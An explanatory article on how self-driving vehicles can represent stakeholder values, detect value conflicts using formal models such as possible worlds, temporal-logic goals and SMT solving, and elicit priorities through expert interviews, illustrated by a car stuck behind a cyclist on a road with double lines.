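# Representing Values and Moral Limits in Self-Driving Vehicles, and Defining When One Has Failed Morally

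## Why traffic rules are not enough for a self-driving vehicle

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle in which an automated system perceives the surroundings, decides what to do and drives without continuous human control. Researchers who study how such a system ought to behave call it an autonomous traffic agent, or an agent. *Brake or Drive* (Rakow and Schwammberger, 2023) uses the term for vehicles at levels three to five on the automation scale of the standards body SAE International, which range from cars that drive themselves only in specific situations to fully automated ones. An agent constantly trades off things people care about: safety, obedience to the law, a cyclist's comfort, a passenger's time and fuel. Its stakeholders, meaning everyone with a legitimate interest in how it behaves, include passengers, other road users, residents, manufacturers and lawmakers, and they do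 not all want the same thing.

A self-driving vehicle repeatedly senses, plans and acts. Software uses data from sensors such as cameras and radar to estimate the location of the road and the position and motion of vehicles and people. A planner then computes a trajectory, a path that fixes the vehicle's position and speed at each moment, and a controller turns the trajectory into steering, braking and acceleration. The trade-offs happen during planning. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, tested in simulation, whose planner searches for the path with the lowest weighted sum of four measures: length, lack of smoothness, closeness to obstacles, and entry into areas that traffic rules prohibit. Whoever sets the weights decides how much longer a path the vehicle should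 take to stay farther from an obstacle, whether or not they see this as an ethical decision.

Designers also decide where the agent may drive itself. The operational design domain (ODD) sets out the road, weather, speed and other conditions for which they built it. According to the introduction to the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, the type of road, time of day, weather, location and speed may all restrict a vehicle's ability to drive itself. Within its ODD, an agent will often have several safe manoeuvres available, and these functional limits give it no basis for choosing between them.

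### Values, goals, rules and moral boundaries

*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build people's values into the planner. Designers first express the values as prioritized goals, then turn the goals into rules and constraints that limit which actions the agent can choose in real time.

A car passing a cyclist illustrates the difference between values, goals, rules and moral boundaries. A value is something a stakeholder considers important, here the cyclist's comfort. No sensor measures comfort directly, so designers need a goal, a checkable condition on the vehicle's behaviour that stands in for the value, such as leaving at least 1.5 metres beside the cyclist. A rule is an instruction that constrains what the vehicle does, often taken directly from traffic law, such as the ban on overtaking across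 a solid double line. A moral boundary is a limit that the vehicle may not cross for the sake of ordinary gains elsewhere. The vehicle might be allowed to cross the double line in some circumstances, but no amount of time saved would justify putting the cyclist in serious danger.

An agent can meet every goal its designers wrote down without serving the values behind those goals. Rakow and colleagues describe an agent that passes cyclists lawfully, at a distance it treats as safe, but still makes them uncomfortable. When developers show the scene to stakeholders with different lighting and road surfaces, they may find that splash water, noise or obstruction also matter.

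### What traffic law leaves open

One way to make an agent behave well is to give it the traffic law in machine-readable form. Schwammberger and the computer scientist Gleifer Vaz Alves sketched such a "Digital Highway Code" in 2022. Building one means dealing with vague and culturally varied wording, translating the rules, finding those that conflict, deciding which has priority in which situation, and verifying that an agent can follow the result. Rakow and Schwammberger argue that nobody can do all of this without moral values, because someone has to interpret the wording and decide which rule gives way.

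One of their examples is a car in the path of an ambulance. Drivers often mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle through, although they are supposed to keep off it. Under rule 145, in the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, drivers must not drive on a pavement except to gain lawful access to property "or in the case of an emergency". Under rule 219, in the Highway Code's *Road users requiring extra care (204 to 225)*, they should let emergency vehicles pass while complying with all traffic signs, and avoid mounting the kerb. It is unclear whether a stranger's heart attack counts as an emergency for the car in front. If it does, the car may use the pavement, though this goes against the advice about the kerb. If it does not, the car has to stay on the road, and the ambulance must wait where the road is too narrow to pass. A human driver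 can decide this on the spot, but a programmer has to choose an interpretation in advance.

Some conflicts have a fixed answer. A police officer's direction, for example, prevails even if it means breaking a traffic rule. Others depend on the situation, and Rakow and Schwammberger propose searching for these in steps using formal verification, which checks a mathematical model exhaustively. The search would start with the rules alone, under which limits of 50 km/h and 100 km/h appear to conflict. Adding context removes this conflict, since one limit applies in villages and the other outside them. Adding a model of the particular vehicle removes more conflicts. For example, a small pizza-delivery robot is so light that it never has to choose between making way for an emergency vehicle and respecting the load limit of the bridge ahead.

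The remaining conflicts need a moral judgement. For example, an agent taking a badly injured person to hospital may be stuck behind a very slow vehicle, with dense oncoming traffic and an empty pavement alongside. *Brake or Drive* suggests that mounting the pavement is acceptable if it can save lives and causes neither injury nor damage. However, the paper is a research plan, and its proposal that moral values can settle such conflicts is still a hypothesis. It also expects many conflicts to fall in a grey area where the agent cannot decide.

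Many traffic rules are also advice rather than commands. In the Highway Code, "must" and "must not" mark legal requirements, and breaking one is a criminal offence. Ignoring a rule worded with "should" or "do not" does not in itself lead to prosecution, but a court may take it as evidence of liability. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, went through all 307 rules by hand and built a prototype adviser that attaches "must" or "should" to each action. When two "should" rules conflict, the vehicle may follow either or neither. Rakow and Schwammberger point out that this does not settle how the vehicle is to choose, or what happens when two "must" rules conflict.

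The "should" rules cover much of ordinary driving. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a later formalisation that began with the Code's rules on junctions, notes that most rules without a "must" describe how a good driver behaves, in terms that people can interpret but machines may not be able to. Such advice can conflict when a driver is behind a cyclist. Rule 163, in the Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph, and to wait behind if they cannot. Rule 169 advises them not to hold up a long queue and, if necessary, to pull in where it is safe. On a narrow road with nowhere to pull in, a driver may be unable to follow both rules. Even a "must" rule can require judgement. Rule 144 prohibits driving "without reasonable consideration for other road users", and measurements alone cannot show whether a manoeuvre was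 considerate.

A speed limit sets only a maximum, so a self-driving vehicle must still choose a speed within it. On a British single carriageway, the limit for a car is normally 60 mph. Under rules 125 and 146 of the Highway Code, this is an absolute maximum and not a target, and drivers should go slower on bends, in bad weather, at night, or when sharing the road with cyclists and pedestrians. A faster trip saves time and a slower one may save fuel, and Rakow and Schwammberger call the choice between them a moral decision. That stretches the word somewhat, because a passenger who pays for the fuel and values the time seems to be expressing a preference. The choice becomes moral once it affects other people, through emissions, delays to traffic behind, or inappropriate speeds, which according to rule 125 intimidate people and deter them from walking, cycling or riding.

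Rakow and Schwammberger argue that even if lawmakers removed the conflicts and vague wording from traffic rules and made them machine-readable, the rules would not cover rare and sudden events, such as a road that floods in heavy rain or a lorry whose load is about to fall in front of the vehicle behind. There may be no time in such events to hand control to a human. This is a good argument that something besides the rules has to guide the vehicle, but it does not show that moral reasoning will work. Rakow and Schwammberger also admit that moral reasoning makes the vehicle's task much harder. Traffic rules mostly rely on information that signs, sirens and markings supply, whereas an instruction to maximise the number of lives saved requires knowing how many lives each option would save.

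### Implicit, explicit and full ethical agents

Designers have to decide how much of the moral evaluation to do in advance and how much to leave to the vehicle. The usual terms for discussing this come from the philosopher James Moor. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* begins with machines that merely have good or bad effects on people, even one as simple as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. Moor's examples are a cash machine that pays out the right amount and an aircraft device that alerts pilots when they are near the ground. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information in various situations and reasonably resolve conflicts between principles. Moor describes it as acting from ethics, not merely according to ethics. A full ethical agent does this too, and also has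 features that people usually attribute to themselves, namely consciousness, free will, and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things). Moor thought full agents were too ambitious a goal for the time being and implicit agents not ambitious enough, so he recommended aiming for explicit agents.

A system that brakes for any obstacle in its path is an implicit ethical agent. A system that compares how waiting behind a cyclist and overtaking would affect the cyclist and the passenger, and whether each is legal, comes closer to being an explicit one. A planner with a fixed weight for obstacle clearance is somewhere between the two. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may in some cases be only a matter of degree.

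Rakow and Schwammberger want explicit agents, though they define the categories a little differently. An implicit agent's moral evaluation is completely preprogrammed, while a full agent makes moral decisions with full autonomy; they set consciousness aside. An explicit agent helps judge which option is more ethical, but humans largely determine the standards. Their main reason for wanting explicit agents is that other people on the road apply common sense and moral values, so an agent has to predict those people, behave in ways they can predict, and win their acceptance. The need for prediction is a weak reason on its own, because a statistical model of how drivers behave could forecast a courteous gesture without evaluating it. The flooded road and the falling load illustrate a stronger reason. When a situation arises that nobody foresaw, a list of fixed responses may contain nothing suitable,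 and the agent still has to do something.

Under this proposal, several stakeholders would each specify a moral theory, an account of what makes an action right, and the agent would apply these theories in order of priority instead of picking its own morality. The legislature's theory would come first and would put protecting lives ahead of preventing injury and damage. A manufacturer's theory would rank considerably lower. The agent could also consider the user's wishes about fuel and travel time, which it might learn from examples. The proposal leaves the question of how to combine partly contradictory theories to future work. Where the agent cannot judge with enough confidence, control would return to a person. Rakow and colleagues later developed this idea into the value-aligned operational design domain (VODD), which adds to an ODD the goals an agent may sacrifice on its own.

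### Rare dilemmas and everyday conflicts

Much research on the ethics of self-driving vehicles has focused on trolley problems, thought experiments in which someone must choose who will die. These are moral dilemmas, where every option, including doing nothing, is wrong in some way. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), a plain-language article by Rakow and her co-authors, gives a milder example. A dog runs onto a suburban road, and the car can swerve towards an oncoming vehicle that might make room, steer into the roadside barrier, or hit the dog.

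In a value conflict, every option compromises some relevant value, but none of them need be wrong. Rakow and colleagues give the example of one truck overtaking another on a motorway. The slower truck may ease off to let traffic flow more smoothly, although its goal is a timely delivery and no regulation requires it to slow down. Other difficult situations involve no value conflict. When another car cuts in sharply, avoiding a collision benefits everyone involved, and the difficulty is one of skill.

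Everyday traffic conflicts have lower stakes than trolley problems, but they happen all the time. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, observe that human drivers resolve them case by case, whereas an automated system has to encode the choices for every vehicle that runs it. A slightly inconsiderate habit in one driver bothers a few people, but if a whole fleet has it, everyone who uses the road has to put up with it.

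The running example is a scenario that Suryana and colleagues put to 18 experts on automated vehicles. A passenger is on the way to an important meeting and will arrive on time, in 20 minutes, if the vehicle keeps its speed. The vehicle catches up with a cyclist travelling at half that speed. Solid double yellow lines prohibit crossing from either direction, no safe passing zone is in sight, and the opposite lane is empty. If the vehicle stays behind, it obeys the law, but the passenger loses time and the cyclist is put under stress if it follows closely. If it crosses the lines, it can give the cyclist plenty of room, but it breaks the law. If it squeezes past without crossing, it leaves the cyclist less room. British law compromises on a similar road by letting drivers cross a solid white line to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less, provided the road is clear (rule 129). If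 the cyclist is travelling at 12 mph, this exception no longer applies, even though the situation is almost the same for the cyclist and the passenger.

Designers can write the case up as a conflict scenario, a structured description of a traffic situation in which the agent cannot meet all the goals that represent values. Such scenarios help designers find tensions they might otherwise overlook, but they do not establish whether the agent's response is a moral failure. In July 2025, Rakow and colleagues named as an open question "how to define when an agent has failed morally". Designers cannot define moral failure as breaking a rule, because crossing the lines may be the better choice, or as compromising a value, because every option in a value conflict compromises one. Rakow and colleagues also ask how often, and under what circumstances, an agent may disregard the goals that express its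 moral and social obligations before people should regard it as misaligned.

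## How an agent can detect that values conflict

Someone has to notice a value conflict before anyone can judge how a self-driving vehicle handled it. Traffic engineers have long used the word "conflict" for near-collisions, in which road users will hit each other unless someone changes speed or direction. That definition does not cover a car that is stuck behind a cyclist and cannot both obey the law and get its passenger to a meeting on time, because nobody is about to collide.

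*Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019) proposed a broader definition of conflict that a computer can check. It builds on the work of Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist and pioneer of peace research, who described conflict as a triangle. *Rethinking Conflict*, from TRANSCEND, the peace network Galtung founded, labels the corners attitude, behaviour and contradiction. Damm and colleagues call them inconsistent beliefs, opposing actions and incompatible goals. Galtung's attitudes include emotions such as hatred, which the traffic model does not represent.

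The TRANSCEND text warns that people who confuse conflict with violence overlook a clash of goals until the first violent act. Engineers who look only for near-collisions may likewise miss a conflict until a near-collision occurs.

### Possible worlds, goals and strategies

The main example in Damm and colleagues' work is set on a two-lane motorway. Car A is heading for an obstacle in its lane and needs to move left. Car B is approaching from behind in the left lane. A's radar indicates that B is fast, but its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, indicates that B is slow.

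The software sorts the evidence into the largest groups that contain no contradiction, without first deciding which sensor is right. Each group gives a set of possible worlds. A possible world is a model of how the traffic has developed so far and how it could continue, depending on what A, B and the surroundings do. B is fast in some of A's possible worlds and slow in others. In this framework, an agent "believes" whatever is true in all the worlds its evidence leaves open. Each piece of evidence keeps a label naming its source, so the software can later trace a conflict back to the radar or the lidar.

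Goals concern what happens over time, so Damm and colleagues write them in linear temporal logic, which adds operators to ordinary logic for statements about a sequence of moments. "Always", written G for "globally", means that a condition holds at every moment from now on. It suits what *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls invariant goals, which are constraints such as safety that a vehicle must maintain continuously. "Eventually", written F for "finally", means that a condition holds at some moment, and it suits transient goals, such as reaching a destination. Other operators express "next" and "until".

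A longer preprint of the same work, *Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019), adds time limits to these operators:

- Comfort: G≤3 (A's speed is slow or medium), meaning at every moment for the next three steps.
- Getting round the obstacle: F≤5 (A changes lane), meaning at some moment within five steps.
- Avoiding collisions: G≤10 (A's position differs from B's position and from the obstacle's).

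In the collision formula, "position" means distance along the road and doesn't include the lane, so two cars driving safely side by side would violate the goal. A designer could easily correct this flaw, but it shows that a goal can diverge from the value behind it even in a toy example.

Damm and colleagues then give a numerical weight to each set of goals rather than to each goal. In one example, avoiding collisions and driving comfortably together have a weight of 2, avoiding collisions alone has a weight of 1, and every other set, including comfort alone, has a weight of 0. Comfort therefore cannot make up for a collision. If each goal scored one point, a comfortable drive that ended in a crash would count as much as an uncomfortable drive that did not.

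A strategy is a rule that selects A's next action from what its software has recorded so far. It is a winning strategy for a set of goals if it achieves all of them in every possible world. Suppose that A's only goals are to avoid collisions and drive comfortably. A can achieve both by staying in its lane until B has passed, whether B is fast or slow, so it has a winning strategy without finding out which sensor is wrong. The strategy may still fail on the road if the sensors have missed something and none of the possible worlds is accurate.

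### When two vehicles are in conflict

If both cars have complete information, A and B are in conflict when three conditions hold:

1. A would achieve its goals if B did what A requested.
2. B would achieve its goals if A did what B requested.
3. It is impossible to achieve both sets of goals.

The first two conditions exclude goals that could not be achieved anyway. If a landslide has closed the whole road, A cannot get through, but that is not a conflict with B.

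Real vehicles have incomplete information, so Damm and colleagues also define a "believed possible conflict", which depends only on A's possible worlds. The definition starts with the highest-weighted sets of goals that A could be certain of achieving if it could choose B's actions as well as its own. Each plan for achieving them has a part for A and a part for B. But in any possible world, B might instead follow its part of a plan that achieves the best set of goals available to B there. A believes it is in a possible conflict if, for each of its own plans, there is some possible world and some such plan for B in which the two cars, each driving its own part, fail to achieve both sets of goals.

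The definition treats B as neither helpful nor hostile. When A and B are driving side by side and both give priority to avoiding a crash, A does not have to allow for B suddenly swerving into it. But if B cannot achieve any of its goals, for instance because a broken-down car ahead of it makes a collision unavoidable, the model makes no assumption about what B will do, and A believes that it is in conflict.

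A plan also counts as failing if it defeats only B's goals. There is still a conflict if A could achieve all its goals by forcing its way into the left lane, but B would have to brake and lose the speed it was entitled to expect. Because the definition covers B's goals as well as A's, it is a plausible starting point for detecting moral conflicts.

### Four levels of resolution

Some conflicts disappear when the cars exchange information, while others require one of them to give something up. Damm and colleagues arrange the remedies in four levels, each requiring more cooperation and leaving the cars less privacy than the one before.

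**Sharing observations.** Suppose A should move over directly behind B if B is fast, but in front of B if B is slow. A's radar and lidar give conflicting readings of B's speed, so no single strategy works in every possible world. B then sends a message that it is fast. If A's software treats this message as more reliable than its own sensors, it discards the worlds in which B is slow, and moving over behind B becomes a winning strategy.

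**Sharing strategies.** Now suppose A has established that B is fast, but B is still far enough away to brake sharply. If B braked, A should move over in front of it after all. A asks whether B plans to slow down, and B replies that it does not, which removes the remaining uncertainty. In the preprint's version, B has to disclose its speed for the next three steps.

**Sharing goals.** If B does not disclose its plans, A can tell B what it is trying to achieve and ask B to take this into account. If B adopts A's goal, A can again discard the worlds in which B slows down. B may then have to change its driving to keep the agreement, whereas at the first two levels it only had to provide information.

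**Agreeing which goals to sacrifice.** In the last version, A has to change lane immediately and drive fast, B also has to drive fast, and both have to avoid a collision. They cannot achieve all these goals, so they look for the highest-weighted combination that some joint strategy can achieve. Avoiding collisions comes first, and B's goals take priority over A's because B is already in the fast lane. Both cars stay safe, B keeps its speed, and A gives up both driving fast and changing lane immediately.

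The moral question arises mainly at this fourth level, and Damm and colleagues do not answer it. They say that the weights will have to reflect morality and law, but not how to obtain them. Giving priority to the car in the fast lane is a reasonable convention for ordinary traffic, but it would be harder to defend if A were taking an injured person to hospital. The first three levels depend on honest messages. The examples assume that B tells the truth, but a manufacturer whose cars gained priority by exaggerating their speed would have a reason to let them do it.

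### Searching for conflicts by computer

Damm and colleagues' algorithm first constructs A's possible worlds from the available evidence. It then lists every joint strategy that would achieve one of A's best sets of goals with B's help, and tests each against the strategies that B might choose in each world. It discards any strategy that fails a test and stores the evidence responsible for the failure. A can use any strategy that survives. If none does, A is in a believed conflict, and the algorithm works through the four levels, using the stored evidence to identify what information or concession would help. It repeats the search whenever it obtains new information or a concession, and stops when it finds a strategy or the fourth level fails.

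The tests use an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true at once. To check a strategy, the software describes everything that could happen if the cars followed it and adds the condition that the goal is not achieved. If the solver finds a case that meets all these conditions, that case is a way for the strategy to fail. If no such case exists, the strategy is certain to achieve the goal within the model.

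Damm and colleagues implemented this procedure in a Java program that uses the Yices solver, and tried it on variations of the motorway example. The two cars move in jumps from one position to the next, change lane and drive at different speeds. The experiment shows that a computer can carry out the procedure, but not that it can do so fast enough for a moving vehicle. Damm and colleagues did not design the procedure for efficiency. In the preprint's model, a car can change lane or stay, and can accelerate, brake or hold its speed, which gives up to six options at each step. Over ten steps, that gives about 60 million possible sequences for one car, not counting strategies that react to the other car.

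The model also covers only two agents at a time. The preprint treats all other road users as part of a fully hostile environment, so A has to plan for the worst possible behavior from a third car but not from B. A could negotiate with several cars in turn, but the preprint gives no procedure for three cars to reach a joint agreement.

Damm and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finishes, but the proof depends on assumptions they call artificial. They assume that the number of facts and the time horizon are finite, that A's view of the road does not change while the program runs, and that the cars never get stuck waiting for each other's replies. They also assume that new information only eliminates possible worlds, although in reality a message from another car might reveal a possibility that A had not considered. Even under these assumptions, the algorithm may finish without a resolution,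 and an outside arbiter must then settle the matter. Damm and colleagues leave time limits and monitoring to future work.

### Actual conflicts and believed conflicts

A's beliefs may be wrong, so the model includes one special world that represents what is really happening. This separates actual conflicts from believed ones. If A believes in a conflict that is not actual, a joint solution exists but A's software has not found it. The contradictory sensors can cause this. A may be unable to settle on a plan even though the real B is fast and moving over behind it would suit both cars.

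The opposite error, missing an actual conflict, is morally more worrying. Rakow and colleagues describe a prototype with two goals, saving travel time and avoiding discomfort to vulnerable road users. It overtakes cyclists too closely for their comfort and cannot detect this. Its goals actually conflict, but it does not believe that they do. Running the 2019 algorithm more carefully would not reveal the conflict, because the algorithm searches only the worlds that the agent considers possible. Designers can find the conflict by modelling the cyclist's reactions separately or by asking cyclists.

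Each corner of the triangle suggests a way to remove such a conflict. Designers can change the agent's beliefs by adding sensors or software that recognise signs of discomfort, its behaviour by disabling close overtaking, or its goals by relaxing the travel-time target and giving more priority to distance. Galtung's *Theories of conflict* makes a similar point about conflict in general. It calls a set of aims contradictory if achieving one impedes another, but adds that aims incompatible in the present situation may become compatible if people change the situation.

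These remedies are not equally good. Better sensors only let the agent detect the cyclist's discomfort, and it still has to decide how to respond. A ban on close overtaking protects the cyclist even when the sensors fail, but it delays the passenger on every narrow road.

### A conflict with an imagined agent

The 2019 model concerns vehicles that get in each other's way. When a car is stuck behind a cyclist and may not cross the line, its goals for its passenger conflict instead with its obligations to other people. Rakow and colleagues represent this as a conflict between the vehicle, A, and an imagined agent, E, which embodies A's moral and social obligations. In this example, E's goals could be to stay within the lines and to leave the cyclist at least 1.5 metres of space. Unlike another car, E cannot hinder A, so A can always disregard it.

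Rakow and colleagues do not restate the 2019 definition for this case, but its consequences are easy to work out. Since E has no actions, a joint plan for A and E is simply a plan for A. With complete information, the three conditions become:

1. A can achieve its own goals.
2. A can meet its obligations.
3. A cannot do both.

The cyclist example satisfies all three. The car can arrive on time by overtaking or meet E's goals by staying a comfortable distance behind, but it cannot do both on this road.

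With incomplete information, A is in a believed conflict if every strategy that secures its own best set of goals falls short, in at least one possible world, of the best that A could have done for E's goals there. A no longer has to predict E's behaviour, but it may still be uncertain about the road. If dirt on the camera makes it unclear whether the line is solid or broken, the line is solid in some of A's possible worlds and broken in others. In the worlds with a solid line, overtaking in time for the meeting means breaking the law, so A is in a believed conflict. If a clearer image shows that the line is broken, the conflict disappears.

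Most of the resolution procedure is of no use here, because E has no sensors or plans of its own and A's designers have already written E's goals into the software. A can still look for more information about the road, but after that only the fourth level is left, where A decides what to sacrifice. Unlike B in a conflict between two cars, E cannot refuse a bad bargain, so the result depends entirely on the priorities the designers gave A.

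The reduced definition also has a weakness when obligations conflict. Suppose debris forces the car either to cross the solid line or to pass within 1.5 metres of the cyclist, and E's weights put the cyclist first. The best achievable set of E's goals then contains only the goal of keeping that distance. If the car crosses the line and also achieves its own goals, there is no conflict under the definition, even though the car has broken one of its obligations. If the two obligations have equal weight, there is a conflict, because whichever one the car meets, it fails to achieve an equally good alternative.

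In the most extreme case, A cannot meet any of E's goals, so the best achievable set is empty. Any action achieves an empty set, so there is no conflict with E under the definition, even though A must violate every obligation it has. The same rule was a sensible precaution for two cars, because a car with no achievable goals might do anything. The precaution has no effect with E, because E cannot act.

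With the reduced definition, A can therefore detect a conflict between its mission and its obligations, but it can miss a moral dilemma, in which it cannot meet all its obligations. Designers could fix this by testing A's strategies against all of E's goals instead of the best achievable set. A conflict would then exist whenever no strategy that achieves A's own best goals also meets every obligation, which is close to what Rakow and colleagues mean by a value conflict.

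### Winning and dominant strategies

Rakow and colleagues summarise the 2019 model as saying that an agent is in conflict if, as far as it can tell from its beliefs, it has no dominant strategy, meaning one that meets the goals better than every other. The 2019 definition instead uses winning strategies, and lacking a dominant strategy is not the same as lacking a winning one.

In the usual computer science definition, a strategy is dominant if it succeeds in every situation where some alternative would have succeeded (Finkbeiner and Passing, 2022, *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness (Full Version)*). Every winning strategy is dominant, and if a winning strategy exists, every dominant strategy is winning (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024, *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*). However, a dominant strategy can exist when no winning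 one does, so fewer situations count as conflicts if the test is the lack of a dominant strategy rather than the lack of a winning one.

Suppose A has stopped behind the obstacle and is waiting for a gap in traffic. It has no winning strategy, because nothing it does can guarantee a gap. But moving over at the first safe gap is a dominant strategy, because no other strategy would succeed where this one fails, so A's software can easily decide what to do. Now suppose instead that A must choose immediately between speeding up to move in ahead of B and braking to move in behind it. If only speeding up works when B slows down, and only braking works when B keeps its speed, A has neither a winning nor a dominant strategy.

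Damm and colleagues say that their definition can use different types of strategy, and they list winning, dominant and admissible ones. The essential condition for them is that A cannot achieve its goals alone but could with B's help. *Admissibility Over Winning* (2024), which considers robots that have no winning strategy, calls a strategy admissible if no other strategy is at least as good in all circumstances and better in some. De Giacomo and colleagues call such strategies "best-effort" and note that one always exists. So if a conflict simply meant that the agent had no suitable strategy, there would be no conflicts once admissible strategies counted as suitable.

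Two agents can also fail to meet a shared goal when each follows a dominant strategy. Finkbeiner and Passing describe two programs that must each eventually send a message. Waiting for the other to go first is a dominant strategy for each program, because if the other sends its message, the waiting program follows and the joint goal is met, and if the other never does, the joint goal fails whatever the waiting program does. But when both wait, neither ever sends a message. Two cars that each yield at opposite ends of a narrow stretch of road could get stuck in the same way if their shared goal is for both to get through. Each has a dominant strategy, so neither would detect a conflict, and both would wait indefinitely.

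Whether the agent detects a conflict with E depends on how it compares its options. If, in the cyclist example, the agent treats punctuality, the solid line and the cyclist's distance as one combined requirement, no strategy can meet it. No strategy then fails where another would have succeeded, so every strategy is dominant under Finkbeiner and Passing's definition, and the agent detects no conflict even though the case plainly contains one. If the agent compares total weights instead, one option is better whenever the totals differ, and the agent again detects no conflict.

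Comparing the options goal by goal gives a better answer. Waiting behind the cyclist meets both obligations but makes the passenger late, while crossing the line gets the passenger there on time but breaks the law. Neither option is at least as good as the other on every goal, so neither is dominant and the agent detects a conflict. Rakow and colleagues state their condition in words and do not specify which comparison they intend, but this one best fits their account of value conflicts. It still gives the wrong answer when one obligation cannot be met whatever the agent does and a single option is best on every other goal. That option is dominant, so the agent detects no conflict, even though the option compromises a value.

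## Finding out what stakeholders value through interviews, surveys and conflict scenarios

An agent can detect a value conflict only if its designers have given it goals that represent the values at stake. Traffic law and official advice supply some of these goals, such as staying within the lines and leaving a cyclist 1.5 metres of space, but they leave out other things a cyclist cares about, such as staying dry when a car passes. To learn about such values, designers have to ask people, and their findings depend on whom they ask, what they show them and how they interpret the answers.

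### Value sensitive design and the IEEE 7000 standard

Value sensitive design is a general method that Friedman, Kahn and Borning set out for computer systems. It starts from the premise that technology is not neutral between values. *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability* applies the method to self-driving vehicles. Designers carry out three kinds of investigation and repeat them until the results fit together:

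- **Conceptual:** Who are the stakeholders, which values does the vehicle affect, and where do those values clash?
- **Empirical:** Do studies of the people concerned confirm these values, and do people care in practice about what they say they want?
- **Technical:** Which values does the available technology support, and which does it hinder?

The method distinguishes between direct and indirect stakeholders. For self-driving vehicles, the paper counts designers, engineers and occupants as direct stakeholders, and the companies that commission the vehicles and the public, particularly pedestrians, as indirect ones. It adds that this classification can change with the scenario, which matters because a pedestrian in front of the car has more at stake than the engineer who programmed it.

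The paper uses the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's hierarchy to turn values into something engineers can build. Values are at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. For example, a norm that cars should not crowd cyclists could connect the value of a cyclist's comfort to the requirement of 1.5 metres.

Designers may also face what the paper calls moral overload, where stakeholders consider several values equally important but the resulting requirements conflict. For instance, people may want to know how a vehicle makes its decisions and also want their travel data to stay private.

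IEEE 7000, which the engineering association IEEE published in 2021 and which later became an international standard, sets out a model process for addressing ethical concerns during system design. According to Rakow and colleagues, both this standard and value sensitive design emphasise value elicitation, which means identifying what stakeholders value. This process turns stakeholders' expectations, preferences and concerns into requirements that engineers can act on.

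Rakow and colleagues argue that value sensitive design recognises tensions between values but has no formal way to analyse conflicts that change with the situation. A designer who asks people what matters on the road may get a list of values such as safety, privacy and fairness without learning when they conflict.

### Interviews with experts

Suryana and colleagues went further by interviewing 18 experts on automated vehicles about a specific conflict between values. They asked for the experts' reasons as well as their recommendations because they worked from the idea of meaningful human control, which requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and to be traceable to a responsible person.

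Eighteen of the 35 invited experts agreed to take part. Twelve worked in academia and six in industry. Seven were based in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in the United Kingdom and one in Israel. Their fields included motion planning, ethics, traffic psychology and law.

Each interview began with open questions about what a vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, which moral aspects matter and how they might affect the plan. The researchers separated the behaviour an expert recommended, such as slowing down near pedestrians, from the reason for it, such as protecting vulnerable people. They sorted the reasons into 13 categories: obeying traffic rules, social appropriateness, environmental impact, fairness, efficiency, acceptance, adapting to local customs, safety, managing interactions with other road users, comfort, continuous control of the vehicle, vigilance,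 and handing control back to the driver.

Some of the experts' reasons involved things a planner does not usually measure. On fairness, one expert worried that special lanes for automated vehicles would exclude people who could not afford such a vehicle, and another argued that vehicles have a duty to avoid harming animals. On efficiency, one expert pointed out that a vehicle aiming for zero risk might never move.

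The last four interviews produced no new categories, so a few more with similar experts would probably have added little. However, in the preprint by Suryana and colleagues, five of the categories, including environmental impact, each came from a single expert. Any of these might have been missing if that expert had declined the invitation, and a group of cyclists or residents might have added others.

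The researchers also sorted the reasons into four levels, from moral norms to moment-by-moment control. They checked their consistency with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa reached 0.77 for moral reasons but was between 0 and 0.22 for strategic reasons, which concern the whole trip, and for operational ones, which concern steering and braking. They resolved all their differences through discussion, but the low figures mean that another team could easily have sorted the same answers differently.

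### From reasons to an order of priorities

The experts next watched a video of the vehicle behind the cyclist on the road with double yellow lines. The interviewer asked what would happen next and why. Some experts also said what should happen, although the interviewer had not asked this directly. Only one, the specialist in law, said the vehicle should stay behind the cyclist. Several said it should overtake, even if this meant crossing the lines, because waiting could disrupt traffic, put the cyclist under stress and frustrate the passenger.

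The experts cited safety to support opposite manoeuvres. One said the vehicle would stay back to avoid a risky manoeuvre, while another argued that it should overtake because a slow car disrupts the traffic around it. A designer who knew only that experts put safety first would still not know whether to program the vehicle to overtake. Five experts also described a human driver taking control and overtaking. If they are right, a car with a steering wheel could still cross the lines even if it were programmed to follow the rule strictly.

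The researchers then asked the experts to rank the wishes of three parties. The cyclist wanted a safe distance, the road policymakers wanted everyone to keep to their lanes for safety, and the passenger wanted to reach the office on time. One expert refused, arguing that legal and safety obligations should decide the matter. The other 17 answered as follows:

| Party | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
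|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Road policymakers | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Passenger | 0 | 7 | 10 |

Suryana and colleagues derived an order of priorities for this scenario from the interviews. The safety of the most vulnerable people comes before the interests of better-protected ones. The vehicle should obey the law by default, but it may depart from a rule that conflicts with the safety of vulnerable people or with collective interests, as long as it fully maintains safety. Any departure should serve the public good and not just the occupants' convenience.

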